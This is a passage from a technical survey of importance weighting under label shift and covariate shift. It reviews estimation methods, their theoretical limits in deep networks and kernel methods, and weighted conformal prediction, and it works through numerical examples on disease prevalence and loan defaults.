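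The same framework explains why maximum likelihood outperforms the black box method after calibration. A confusion matrix also produces a calibrated classifier, but a crude one, because it gives everyone with the same predicted class the same probabilities. In the first example, these are the 64% and 2.3% used to illustrate EM. Scores of 51% and 99% lead to the same prediction, so the difference between them is lost. Garg and colleagues tested this explanation by running maximum likelihood on such crude probabilities, and it did about as well as the black box method. The advantage therefore comes from the detailed probabilities, not from using a likelihood.

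In their experiments on synthetic data and two image collections, maximum likelihood reduced the mean squared error of the weights by a factor of up to 2 to 10, depending on the size of the shift. One of their synthetic problems shows why the size matters. The two classes are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 1 and −1, and the source is balanced. If the target is balanced too, using the full probabilities instead of the predicted classes reduces the large-sample variance of the estimated class share by a factor of only about 1.2. If just 1% of the target belongs to the first class, the factor is about 4.7, because most inputs predicted to be in that class are then false positives, and only the probabilities distinguish them from the clear cases.

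More target data do not remove the effect of poor calibration. Garg and colleagues bound the error by the sum of a term that shrinks like m^(−1/2) and a term proportional to the calibration error. The calibration error depends on the labelled source data and on whether the calibration method can correct the classifier's errors.

Different calibration methods can lead to different answers, so Tian and colleagues looked for an estimator that needs none. They start from the weighting identity, which for any function h of the inputs gives

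E_p[ w(y) · h(x) ] = E_q[ h(x) ].

Using the classifier's probabilities as h gives a version of the black box method. Tian and colleagues choose h using the theory of efficient estimation and still get the weights by solving linear equations. They report lower errors than both black box methods and uncalibrated maximum likelihood, and results competitive with calibrated maximum likelihood with less computation.

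### Updating the estimate one example at a time

The method of Zhang and colleagues also starts from the classifier's probabilities, but it counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities.

1. Select the target examples with the most confident predictions and use the shares of their predicted classes as the first estimate of q(y). The fraction selected equals the classifier's accuracy on its worst source class.
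2. Go through the remaining examples from the most to the least confident. Correct each one's probabilities with the current estimate, add its most likely class to the count, and update the estimate.
3. Correct the probabilities of all target examples with the final estimate, and count the most likely classes once more.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated label shift. In one example of a severe shift, 44% of the target images belonged to one class and less than 1% to each of six others. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, when 2,500 labelled images were available for calibrating the classifier and estimating the confusion matrix. Vector scaling is a form of calibration that uses a separate multiplier and constant for each class.

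| Calibration | Severe shift: regularized black box | Severe: EM | Severe: incremental | Moderate shift: regularized black box | Moderate: EM | Moderate: incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 | 2.55 | 3.37 | 2.83 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 | 2.45 | 2.10 | 1.40 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 1.47 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
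| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 2.17 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Counting the uncalibrated classifier's predictions without correction gave 50.1 under the severe shift and 9.23 under the moderate one. The results confirm that EM overtakes the black box method only after suitable calibration. The ranking without calibration is less certain, because it depends on how the analyst computes the source shares. Zhang and colleagues divided by the average predicted probabilities, as Alexandari's team had recommended. When they counted the actual source labels instead, EM and the incremental method did better than the black box method even without calibration.

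The incremental method had a lower error than EM in every comparison in the table, but it depends on an accurate classifier. In the disease example, counting the most likely classes would give an estimate of 27.5% even if the method started from the true prevalence of 30%, because the corrected probabilities of 87% and 8% lead to the same predictions as before. More data would not reduce this error. Classes in CIFAR-10 overlap much less, so this problem has little effect there.

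Using better weights to correct the classifier's probabilities raised overall accuracy slightly under severe shift and made no significant difference otherwise. Under severe shift, the average accuracy per class fell considerably. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of current correction methods, but it may instead reflect the choice of measure. The correction makes the classifier predict rare classes less often, which improves overall accuracy but reduces accuracy on those classes. An analyst who cares equally about all classes would want a classifier suited to a balanced population, whatever the class shares in the target population.

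### Confidence regions for the weights

All these methods give a single estimate, and later steps usually treat it as exact. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) shows the problem with this in an example with 100 source and 100 target observations. When the researchers used estimated weights, prediction sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time did so less often, even though the estimates were right on average.

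Li and colleagues address this with a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability in samples of any size. They compute a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each target prediction rate. A set of nonnegative weights w belongs to the region if some matrix C and some rates μ within these intervals satisfy Cw = μ. They show that checking two inequalities per predicted class is enough to determine this. The rate computed from w and the upper ends of the matrix entries' intervals must be at least the lower end of the target rate's interval, and the rate computed from w and the lower ends must be at most its upper end.

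Suppose the data determine each matrix entry in the disease example to within 0.01 and each target rate to within 0.03. Solving a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software handles quickly, gives 2.19 and 4.03 as the smallest and largest possible weights for the sick, so the prevalence lies between about 22% and 40%. An earlier method propagated the intervals through each step of solving the equations, which widens them unnecessarily. In synthetic tests with 200 or more classes, its intervals were typically about 1,900 times as long as those from the linear program.

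### Continuous outcomes

When y is a number, such as a person's income or blood pressure, there is no longer a finite list of weights. The weight is a function w(y), and the system of equations becomes an integral equation:

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) · p(y|x) dy.

*Learning under Target Shift* studies how much data it takes to solve the equation for the weights w when y is continuous. The equation contains only the average of w over the outcomes that are plausible for a given x, and averaging smooths out detail. Suppose that y, given x, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging then shrinks a ripple in w that repeats every 2 units to 0.7% of its original height. To recover the ripple, the analyst would have to magnify it about 140 times, along with any noise of the same shape. Mathematicians call such an equation ill-posed. It is the continuous counterpart of a confusion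 matrix whose smallest singular value is close to zero.

The paper stabilizes the problem with a kernel method that penalizes complicated solutions. It assumes that w has a smoothness index ι above zero, which measures how clearly the features of w appear in the inputs. With N labelled source examples and N unlabelled target inputs, the error shrinks at the rate N^(−ι/(2ι+2)), the best possible under this assumption alone. For ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

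Training a regression with these weights requires a further n labelled examples. The regression achieves the best possible rate only if N is at least about n^((ι+1)/ι). For ι = 1 this is n², so with 1,000 training examples, estimating the weights would take about a million labelled source examples, ignoring constants. Someone with that many labels would have little reason to train the regression on only 1,000 of them. The researchers call the condition somewhat stringent. Earlier methods for continuous outcomes, including Kun Zhang's kernel method, had no explicit rates.

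### Testing for label shift

Correcting for a shift that has not happened only adds noise, so Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for one first. If label shift holds and C has an inverse, the class shares are the same in both populations if and only if the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in both. So the test compares the classifier's predictions on held-out source data with its predictions on the target. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they removed half of the 5s from the source. Their test detected the change more often than a leading kernel test that compared the images themselves, and it improved as the classifier improved.

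The test cannot identify what kind of shift has occurred. In the disease example, the classifier would also flag 27.5% of the target if prevalence had stayed at 10% and the false positive rate had risen from 5% to 21.7%. The black box method would still estimate the prevalence at 30%.

The classifier's predictions are not enough to check the label shift assumption. With as many predicted classes as weights, an invertible system has an exact solution for any set of target rates, so a violation can show up only as negative weights. Lipton and colleagues therefore propose comparing other features of the inputs. Under label shift, the weighted source inputs and the target inputs should have the same average in a kernel feature space, up to sampling error. A large difference shows that label shift does not hold, but a small one is only weak evidence that it does, because the target inputs may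 happen to look like a different mixture of the source classes.

### When the classes themselves change

Suppose the true target prevalence is 30%, but the disease has become milder and the classifier now detects only 60% of the sick. It flags 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5% of the target. The method still assumes that the classifier detects 80%, so it estimates the prevalence as (0.215 − 0.05)/0.75 = 22%. A predicted probability of 50% is then adjusted to 72% instead of 79%. More data would not correct this error, and it cannot be detected from the predictions.

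Another symptom might reveal that a prevalence estimate is wrong. Suppose fever affects 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both populations, and 25% of target patients have a fever. If the prevalence were 22%, only 21% would be expected to have one. With several thousand patients, this difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

The estimate of 22% is closer to the truth than the source prevalence of 10%. Changes among the healthy can bias the estimate more when a disease is rare. If 2% of the target are sick and the false positive rate has doubled to 10%, the classifier flags 11.4% of patients and the estimated prevalence is 8.5%, more than four times the true value.

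Such changes happen even where disease clearly causes the symptoms. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19, where treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed as the share of positive cases rose and fell. Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem in photographs for self-driving cars, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even with weights based on the true class shares, their prediction sets contained the true label less than 90% of the time. Sets based on the whole confidence region did reach 90%, but only because the region was wide enough to compensate for part of the violation of the label shift assumption. The region shrinks as samples grow, which reduces this protection.

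*RLSbench* is a large set of tests for what Garg and colleagues call relaxed label shift, where p(y) may change in any way and p(x|y) may differ slightly between the populations. They took 14 collections of images, texts and tables in which p(x|y) differs for natural reasons, such as slides of possible tumours from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years. The class shares in these collections hardly differ, so the researchers changed the shares in the target. This gave 560 pairs of source and target data, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

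One study compared 13 popular methods that adapt a classifier with unlabelled target inputs, for instance by training it on its own predictions for those inputs. These methods often helped when the class shares stayed the same. When the shares changed severely, many did worse than a classifier trained only on source data, and so did several methods designed for this situation.

Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method. During training, they resampled the source data so that all classes were equally common, and did the same for the target data using predicted labels, since the true ones were unknown. After training, they estimated the target class shares and corrected the classifier's probabilities with the formula that underlies the EM algorithm. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares changed a lot, and changed it by less than half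 a point when the shares stayed the same. The correction can therefore be worthwhile even when p(x|y) changes somewhat. But the gains come from using both steps together, on top of methods that also adapt to the new inputs, so they do not show how accurate the estimated class shares were.

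## Whether flexible models and deep networks need weights, from 2018

A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights affect where. Deep neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, so they don't have to fit some examples worse to fit others better. Since 2018, researchers have studied whether weights still affect such flexible models, and whether the models predict worse without them.

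### Class weights that fade during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and repeated this with nine random starting points.

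Early in training, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs followed the weights. The differences then shrank, and by the end of training the share had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened with photographs of other things, such as frogs and trucks, and with random noise.

For an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which average out much of the randomness, so the difference does not show that the weights matter less than the starting point.

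Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded again, but this took over 100 epochs with the more extreme weights. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so weights can still make a difference in ordinary use. Some networks on CIFAR-10 also needed up to 200 epochs to settle, while Lipton's earlier label-shift experiments had stopped after 10.

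Several changes to the training affected the result.

| Change | Effect of the class weights after long training |
|---|---|
| L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters) | Partly restored |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Still absent |
| Batch normalization (rescaling values inside the network) | Some effect remained, and vanished without it |
| Wrong labels for 5% of each class | Still very small |

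Removing training examples of one class, by contrast, made the networks predict the other class more often. Weighting the loss to make up for the missing examples did not restore the balance.

The test with wrong labels matters because cats and dogs rarely look alike, so with correct labels, class weights barely change the best boundary between them. With 5% of the labels flipped, the odds that a clear picture of a cat is labeled "dog" are 1 to 19. A weight of 256 on dogs raises these odds to about 13 to 1, so calling every image a dog would minimize the weighted risk. Instead, the networks fitted the wrong labels individually, and their overall predictions hardly changed.

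### Why the effect fades

Let y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) be the output of a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x). The margin m = y · f(x) is positive if the prediction is right, and larger if the classifier is more confident. The usual loss for training such a classifier is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

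A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its output, so the margins keep growing. A difference of 5.5 is large when the margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = a(x − b), where b is the boundary and a is the steepness. There is a positive example at x = 1 with weight 256 and a negative one at x = −1 with weight 1. The loss is then about

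256 · e^(−a(1 − b)) + e^(−a(1 + b)).

For a given a, the best boundary makes the two terms equal, which gives b = −ln 256 / (2a) ≈ −2.77/a. At a = 2 the boundary is at −1.39, so the classifier misclassifies the negative example. At a = 5 it is at −0.55, and at a = 100 it is at −0.03, almost halfway between the examples.

The halfway point is the maximum-margin boundary, which a hard-margin support vector machine would choose. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this boundary whenever a linear classifier can separate the data. Weights cannot move the boundary, because a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and copies do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

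This explains most of Byrd and Lipton's results. L2 regularization keeps *a* from growing, so the weights continue to matter, while dropout does not limit *a*. Removing examples can move the boundary by eliminating those nearest to it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain batch normalization's effect this way, because networks that used it still had large parameters in their last layer.

### Proofs for linear models and networks

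Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if the data are separable, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary under any fixed weights between 1/M and M. After t steps, the difference in direction between the classifier's boundary and the maximum-margin boundary is at most of the order 1/log t. Halving this bound can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million. The bound also contains a constant that is smaller when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary, so weights can affect how fast training converges even if they do not change the final boundary.

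If the data are not separable, the weights do affect the final classifier. Vo (2025) tested this on two interlocking crescents of points in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's study. Logistic regression could not separate the crescents, and its final boundary depended on the weights, whereas a small neural network separated them under every weighting and made final predictions that did not depend on the weights. Vo also tested covariate shift on photographs, but every model was right only about half the time on a two-class task, so that test provides little evidence about weighting.

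For neural networks, Xu and colleagues assume that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, which rules out some common components such as bias terms. They also assume that the network separates the data at some point in training. Under these assumptions, the smallest margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, approaches its largest possible value as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, whatever the importance weights, provided they are bounded. This is weaker than the linear result because different networks can have equally large margins.

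*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) allows the weights to change during training, so its theorems also cover many versions of distributionally robust optimization. This method repeatedly gives more weight to the examples or groups with the highest losses.

The simplest result is for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs, so the total change is also a linear combination of them. If the n inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change fits all n labels. Gradient descent from a given starting point therefore reaches the same parameters under any importance weights that bring the training error to zero.

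The result carries over approximately to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, because such networks behave almost like linear models. The weights must converge to positive values and the learning rate must be small. The upper bound on the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions is then proportional to the width to the power −1/4, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

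L2 regularization helps only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the regularized network still has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. Weighted and unweighted training ended at the same parameters with a weak penalty, but at different parameters with a penalty 100 times as strong.

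Real networks are not infinitely wide, and developers often stop training early. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, but they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training on real applications, even with early stopping. Because the final model depends on the data and the starting point, they suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

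### Changing the loss, the stopping time or the weights

Weights lose their effect because the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) therefore use a loss that falls like a power of the margin, such as 1/m. In the example with two points, the loss becomes

256 / (a(1 − b)) + 1 / (a(1 + b)).

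The factor 1/a is the same in both terms, so the best boundary is b = −15/17 ≈ −0.88 for every a. Because the weight now divides the margin, its effect remains when the classifier is scaled up.

The usual importance weight may be too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained on τ times as many positive as negative examples and tested on equal numbers of each. They proved that, under certain conditions, its error goes to zero if the minority class has a weight near τ³. The importance weight would be τ, so with an imbalance of 10:1, the minority class would need a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

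The cube comes from how the margins depend on the weights. With far more input variables than examples, the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so training can set each margin m_i almost independently. The size of the parameters limits the sum of the squared margins, and minimizing Σ w_i/m_i under this limit makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its weight. Each class pulls the boundary by roughly its number of examples times their margin. To pull equally hard, a class with a tenth of the examples therefore needs margins ten times as large, which takes weights a thousand times as large. At the maximum-margin solution all the margins are about equal, so the majority class pulls ten times as hard.

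Wang and colleagues tested the power-law loss on networks trained until they classified every training example correctly. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training data. The other was to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the smallest of four groups had only 33 training examples. The weighted power-law loss beat the weighted logistic-type loss on both tasks, by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. However, the results were only competitive with those of methods designed for imbalanced data, and the best of these methods was 2 points more accurate on cats and dogs.

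Early stopping also made weights more useful with either loss. Byrd and Lipton had asked how to choose the stopping time, since it determines how much effect the weights have. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on validation data. This is the idea behind importance-weighted cross-validation. It works for any network because longer training does not reduce the effect of the weights on a test score.

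In all these experiments the researchers knew the class weights. For more complicated shifts they would have to estimate the weights, and kernel mean matching, one way to estimate them, works poorly on raw images. It needs good features, which come from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) resolve this circular dependence by re-estimating the weights at every training step.

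1. Run a small batch of source examples and a small batch of labelled target examples through the current network, and compute the loss on each.
2. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the source losses resemble the target losses.
3. Update the network with the weighted source losses, and repeat with new batches.

The method assumes neither covariate shift nor label shift, but it needs some labelled target data. Fang and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to correct a shift in class shares on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Two of the ten classes had 1/100 or 1/200 as many training examples as the others, and the test data were balanced. The table shows the average accuracy over five trials.

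| Weights | Imbalance of 100:1 | Imbalance of 200:1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Kernel mean matching on the images | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Estimated again at every step | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| True weights | 83.3% | 80.2% |

The results varied by one to two points between trials, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Even the true weights hardly helped, as one would expect from Byrd and Lipton's results.

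The gains were much larger when the source labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random and 1,000 correct labels available, accuracy was 44% with kernel mean matching on the images and 80% with the new method. This is probably because a wrongly labelled example would not occur in the target, so its weight should be zero, which removes the example however large the margins become. The theorems of Xu and of Zhai do not cover this case because they require weights that stay above zero.

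Solving a matching problem for every batch is slow. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) no longer solve each problem completely. They report the best results so far for importance weighting, with substantially less computation.

### When unweighted fitting is optimal

Showing that weights have little effect on a network does not show that it would predict better with them. Under covariate shift, a simple inequality suggests that flexible models may not need them. Let e(x) be a model's error at x. If no weight exceeds B, then

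E_q[e(x)²] = E_p[w(x) · e(x)²] ≤ B · E_p[e(x)²].

If a model's error on the source falls to zero with more data, its error on the target does too, even without weights. Weights could then only make the model learn faster.

Importance weights are generally unnecessary under covariate shift when the model has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true relation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves a lower bound on the error of any method, and unweighted maximum likelihood matches it up to a constant factor. The paper's guarantee for unweighted maximum likelihood holds even if the weights are unbounded, whereas its guarantee for weighted likelihood requires bounded weights.

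Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves of almost any shape. It minimizes the mean squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is large for rough functions. They assumed that the true average outcome f(x) belongs to the model class. Without weights, the squared error on the target is at most 4λB‖f‖², the bias from the penalty, plus a term from label noise that grows as λ shrinks.

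For a common family of kernels with smoothness β, the best λ gives an error of the order

(B · log n / n)^(2β/(2β + 1)).

If we ignore the logarithm, the bound depends only on n/B, so a shift with weights of up to 10 has the same effect on the bound as losing nine tenths of the data. Ma and colleagues proved that no method, weighted or unweighted, can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

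The unweighted fit achieves this only with a smaller penalty than would be best for the source alone. The penalty causes the most bias where source data are sparse, and many target inputs may fall there. For β = 1, a shift with B = 8 halves the best λ. Ordinary cross-validation on source data would therefore tend to give too large a penalty, so an analyst who trains without weights may still need them for tuning.

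An alternative to adding a penalty is to minimize the training error among functions with ‖f‖ below a fixed limit. The two methods are equally good without a shift, but Ma and colleagues constructed covariate shifts where the constrained method does not achieve the best possible rate. The function that fits the source data best within the limit can be far from the best one for the target.

If the weights have no upper bound, the guarantee for unweighted fitting no longer applies, and Ma and colleagues use the capped weights mentioned earlier. For a model with D parameters, the squared error of the capped fit is on the order of E_p[w²] · D/n, so doubling the data halves it. The earlier bound of Cortes and colleagues shrinks only with the square root of this quantity, so halving it takes four times as much data. In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*,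 Feng, He and colleagues (2023) extended results of this kind from squared error to other losses, including those for classification and quantile prediction.

All these results assume that the model class contains the truth. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption for kernel ridge regression. They proved that the unweighted fit approaches the model class's best approximation to the truth on the source distribution, while the importance-weighted fit approaches the best approximation on the target distribution. If the class contains the truth, both approximations equal the truth, and the fit approaches it with any weights. Shimodaira's straight line is the special case of a linear kernel.

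A flexible class can also exclude the truth, for example if it contains only smooth functions and the true relation has a jump. But by the inequality above, bounded weights make a difference in the limit only if the class cannot come arbitrarily close to the truth. Functions from a Gaussian kernel can come arbitrarily close to a jump, so for them the weights mainly affect the fit with limited data. Gogolashvili and colleagues similarly explain that larger networks tend to cope better with covariate shift because a larger model class comes closer to containing the truth.

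The argument fails under label shift because the probability of y given x changes. A model that is exactly right for the source is wrong for the target wherever the classes overlap. Most experiments on networks used class weights, so they tested label shift, where even a perfect source model needs a correction. The analyst can make that correction after training, but the network's probabilities need calibrating first because its margins keep growing during training, which makes it increasingly overconfident.

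### Weighted conformal prediction

Weights can also be used to measure how uncertain a trained model's predictions are, whether or not they affect training. Standard conformal prediction, whose sets are meant to contain the true label with probability 1 − α, assumes that the source and target distributions are the same. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted this idea to label shift in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021).

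1. Train a model on one part of the labelled source data and set aside the other n examples.
2. Give each of these n examples a score that is high if its true label is surprising to the model, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
3. For a new target input x and a candidate label y, give each of the n scores a share proportional to its example's weight. The new example also gets a share proportional to its own weight, placed at the highest possible score. The shares add up to 1.
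4. Find the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the bottom, reach 1 − α. Include y in the set if its score is no higher than this threshold.

The new example's weight is w(x) under covariate shift, so the threshold depends on the new input, and w(y) under label shift, so the threshold depends on the candidate label.

To see why this works, suppose we know the n + 1 examples but not which one came from the target. If it was the i-th, the probability of the whole collection is the product of all the source probabilities times w_i, so the chance that it was the i-th is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The new example's score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores with these chances, and it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. In practice its true score is unknown, but replacing it with the highest possible value can only raise the threshold.

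In the earlier disease example, 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients are sick. The classifier gives flagged patients a 64% chance of being sick and the rest 2.3%. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the true diagnosis at least 92% of the time. Without weights, the threshold is 0.36, so flagged patients get the set "sick" and the others get "healthy". These sets contain the true diagnosis for 93.5% of source patients but only 90.5% of target patients. With weights of 3 for the sick and 0.78 for the healthy, the threshold rises to 0.64. Flagged patients then get both labels, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of target patients.

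If the weights are known, the guarantee holds for any model and any sample size. A poor model makes the sets larger but does not lower coverage. The guarantee is an average over the target population, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of patients. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage reaches 1 − α in the limit, as the data for estimating the weights grow. This result also requires that the cumulative shares do not jump exactly at the chosen level. The confidence regions of Li and colleagues address this gap for label shift.

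Podkopaev and Ramdas used the black box method to estimate the weights in two experiments, one on simulated data and one on wine quality data. In both, the uncorrected prediction sets contained the true label less often than intended. The estimated weights restored the intended coverage in the simulation but fell slightly short on the wine data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also discuss a method for label shift that needs no weights. The analyst computes a separate threshold for each class, using only the examples of that class. Since x has the same distribution within each class in both populations, the coverage holds for any class shares. However, the sets can be less informative. In the disease example, this method would give both labels to the 72.5% of target patients whom the classifier does not flag, while the weighted method would give both labels only to the 27.5% whom it flags.

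Under covariate shift, an input with a very large weight gets a prediction set that contains every label. With 1,000 held-out examples whose weights average 1 and an intended coverage of 90%, this happens to any input with a weight above about 111, because its share of the total weight then exceeds 10%. The set is useless for a decision, but it correctly reflects how few source examples resemble that input.

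## Selection that depends on the outcome or on unrecorded variables

The covariate shift assumption usually fails if selection depends on the outcome, or on an unrecorded variable that affects the outcome. Weights based on x alone then cannot remove the bias, no matter how accurate they are or how large the sample is.

### What a weight on x leaves unchanged

A weight w(x) multiplies every example with the same x by the same number. In the weighted data, the share of examples at x that have label y is

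w(x) · p(x) · p(y|x) / Σ w(x) · p(x) · p(y'|x) = p(y|x),

where the sum runs over all labels y'. The factor w(x) · p(x) cancels, so weighting does not change the distribution of y given x. This is true of every positive function w(x), whether it is exact, estimated or capped.

Bayes' rule connects this distribution to the one in the target:

p(y|x) = q(y|x) · P(s=1|x, y) / P(s=1|x).

The distribution of y given x is the same in the selected sample as in the population only if selection is equally likely for every outcome that can occur at x. If y is 0 or 1, selection multiplies the odds that y is 1 at x by P(s=1|x, y=1) / P(s=1|x, y=0), and weights that depend only on x do not undo this.

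A flexible model with enough data therefore learns p(y|x) under any such weights. For a misspecified model, such as a straight line, the weights change only where it fits p(y|x) most closely, and p(y|x) differs from the target's conditional distribution. The weights do not correct the test error estimate either, because the weighted error rate assumes that target labels also follow p(y|x).

The bias is small where one outcome is almost certain, which is probably why kernel mean matching worked on the breast cancer data even though selection depended on the label.

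### A loan example

Suppose a lender has two groups of borrowers of equal size, A and B, with true default rates of 10% and 30%. It has everyone's application form, but it passes many bad loans to a debt collector and loses track of them. It recorded the outcome for 80% of the borrowers who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
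| Recorded as repaid | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| Recorded as defaulted | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Default rate in the records | 5.3% | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| True default rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Selection halves the odds of default in each group. Weighting on x gives the two groups equal shares again, with weights of about 0.95 for A and 1.06 for B. The estimated overall default rate is then 11.5%, the average of 5.3% and 17.6%, still far below 20%.

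Label-shift weights work here because selection depends only on the outcome. Group B makes up 75% of recorded defaulters, 43.75% of recorded repayers and 50% of all borrowers. If t is the true overall default rate, then

0.75 · t + 0.4375 · (1 − t) = 0.5,

so t = 0.2. The weights are 0.2/0.111 = 1.8 for defaulters and 0.8/0.889 = 0.9 for repayers, and the weighted default rates are 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

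Now suppose the collector takes more of group B's bad loans, leaving only 20% of that group's defaulters in the records. Selection then depends on both group and outcome, and both corrections fail. The table compares the estimated overall default rates with the true rate, which is 20% in every case.

| What selection depends on | Estimate with covariate-shift weights | Estimate with label-shift weights |
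|---|---|---|
| Group only (76% of A, 68% of B) | 20% | 28.2% |
| Outcome only | 11.5% | 20% |
| Group and outcome | 7.5% | 38.5% |

In the last case, knowing the true overall rate would not be enough. Label-shift weights based on the correct 20% would give estimated default rates of about 15% in group A and 26% in group B.

Recording another variable can help. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the label rate change differently in each group and assumes only that the remaining inputs keep the same distribution given group and label. In its medical example, the distribution of symptom intensity stays the same among people of the same age and disease status. For the lender, the extra variable could be missed phone bills. Suppose 60% of group B's defaulters and 20% of its repayers have missed one, both in the records and among all the group's borrowers. If 32% of all group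 B borrowers have missed one, the group's default rate must be (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 30%.

### Two explanations for the same data

The lender cannot tell from its own data whether selection depends on the group or on the outcome. Suppose covariate shift held instead of label shift: the true default rates were 5.3% in group A and 17.6% in group B, and the lender kept 76% of group A's files and 68% of group B's regardless of outcome. The records would still contain 720 repaid loans and 40 defaults in group A, and 560 repaid loans and 120 defaults in group B. The application forms would still show 1,000 people in each group.

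Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if p(x, y) and q(x) are known exactly, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one q(y|x). In their example, each class follows a bell curve and the target mixes the two curves in new proportions. The same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, but every classifier has a different target error under the two assumptions. Garg and colleagues also propose estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence. On standard image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but their theorem implies that it must fail for some shifts.

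Label shift can sometimes be rejected without target labels, because it requires the target input distribution to be a mixture of the source class distributions. In the loan example, group B's share of all borrowers would have to lie between its share of recorded repayers (43.75%) and its share of recorded defaulters (75%). A share of 80% would rule out label shift. The test is stricter with three groups, since a single unknown default rate would have to match two independent group shares. But when selection depends on both group and outcome, the lender's data still fit label shift, with a default rate of 38.5%.

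Covariate shift cannot be rejected this way, because for any target input distribution q(x), the joint distribution q(x) · p(y|x) has q(x) as its marginal and satisfies the assumption. If some target inputs never occur in the source, overlap fails, but the source has no labels for those inputs that could contradict the assumption.

Labels from the target population can show which default rate is correct. If the lender traced 100 randomly chosen borrowers from group B, including some whose files it had lost, it could usually distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 17.6%, but another 100 borrowers from the existing records would not help.

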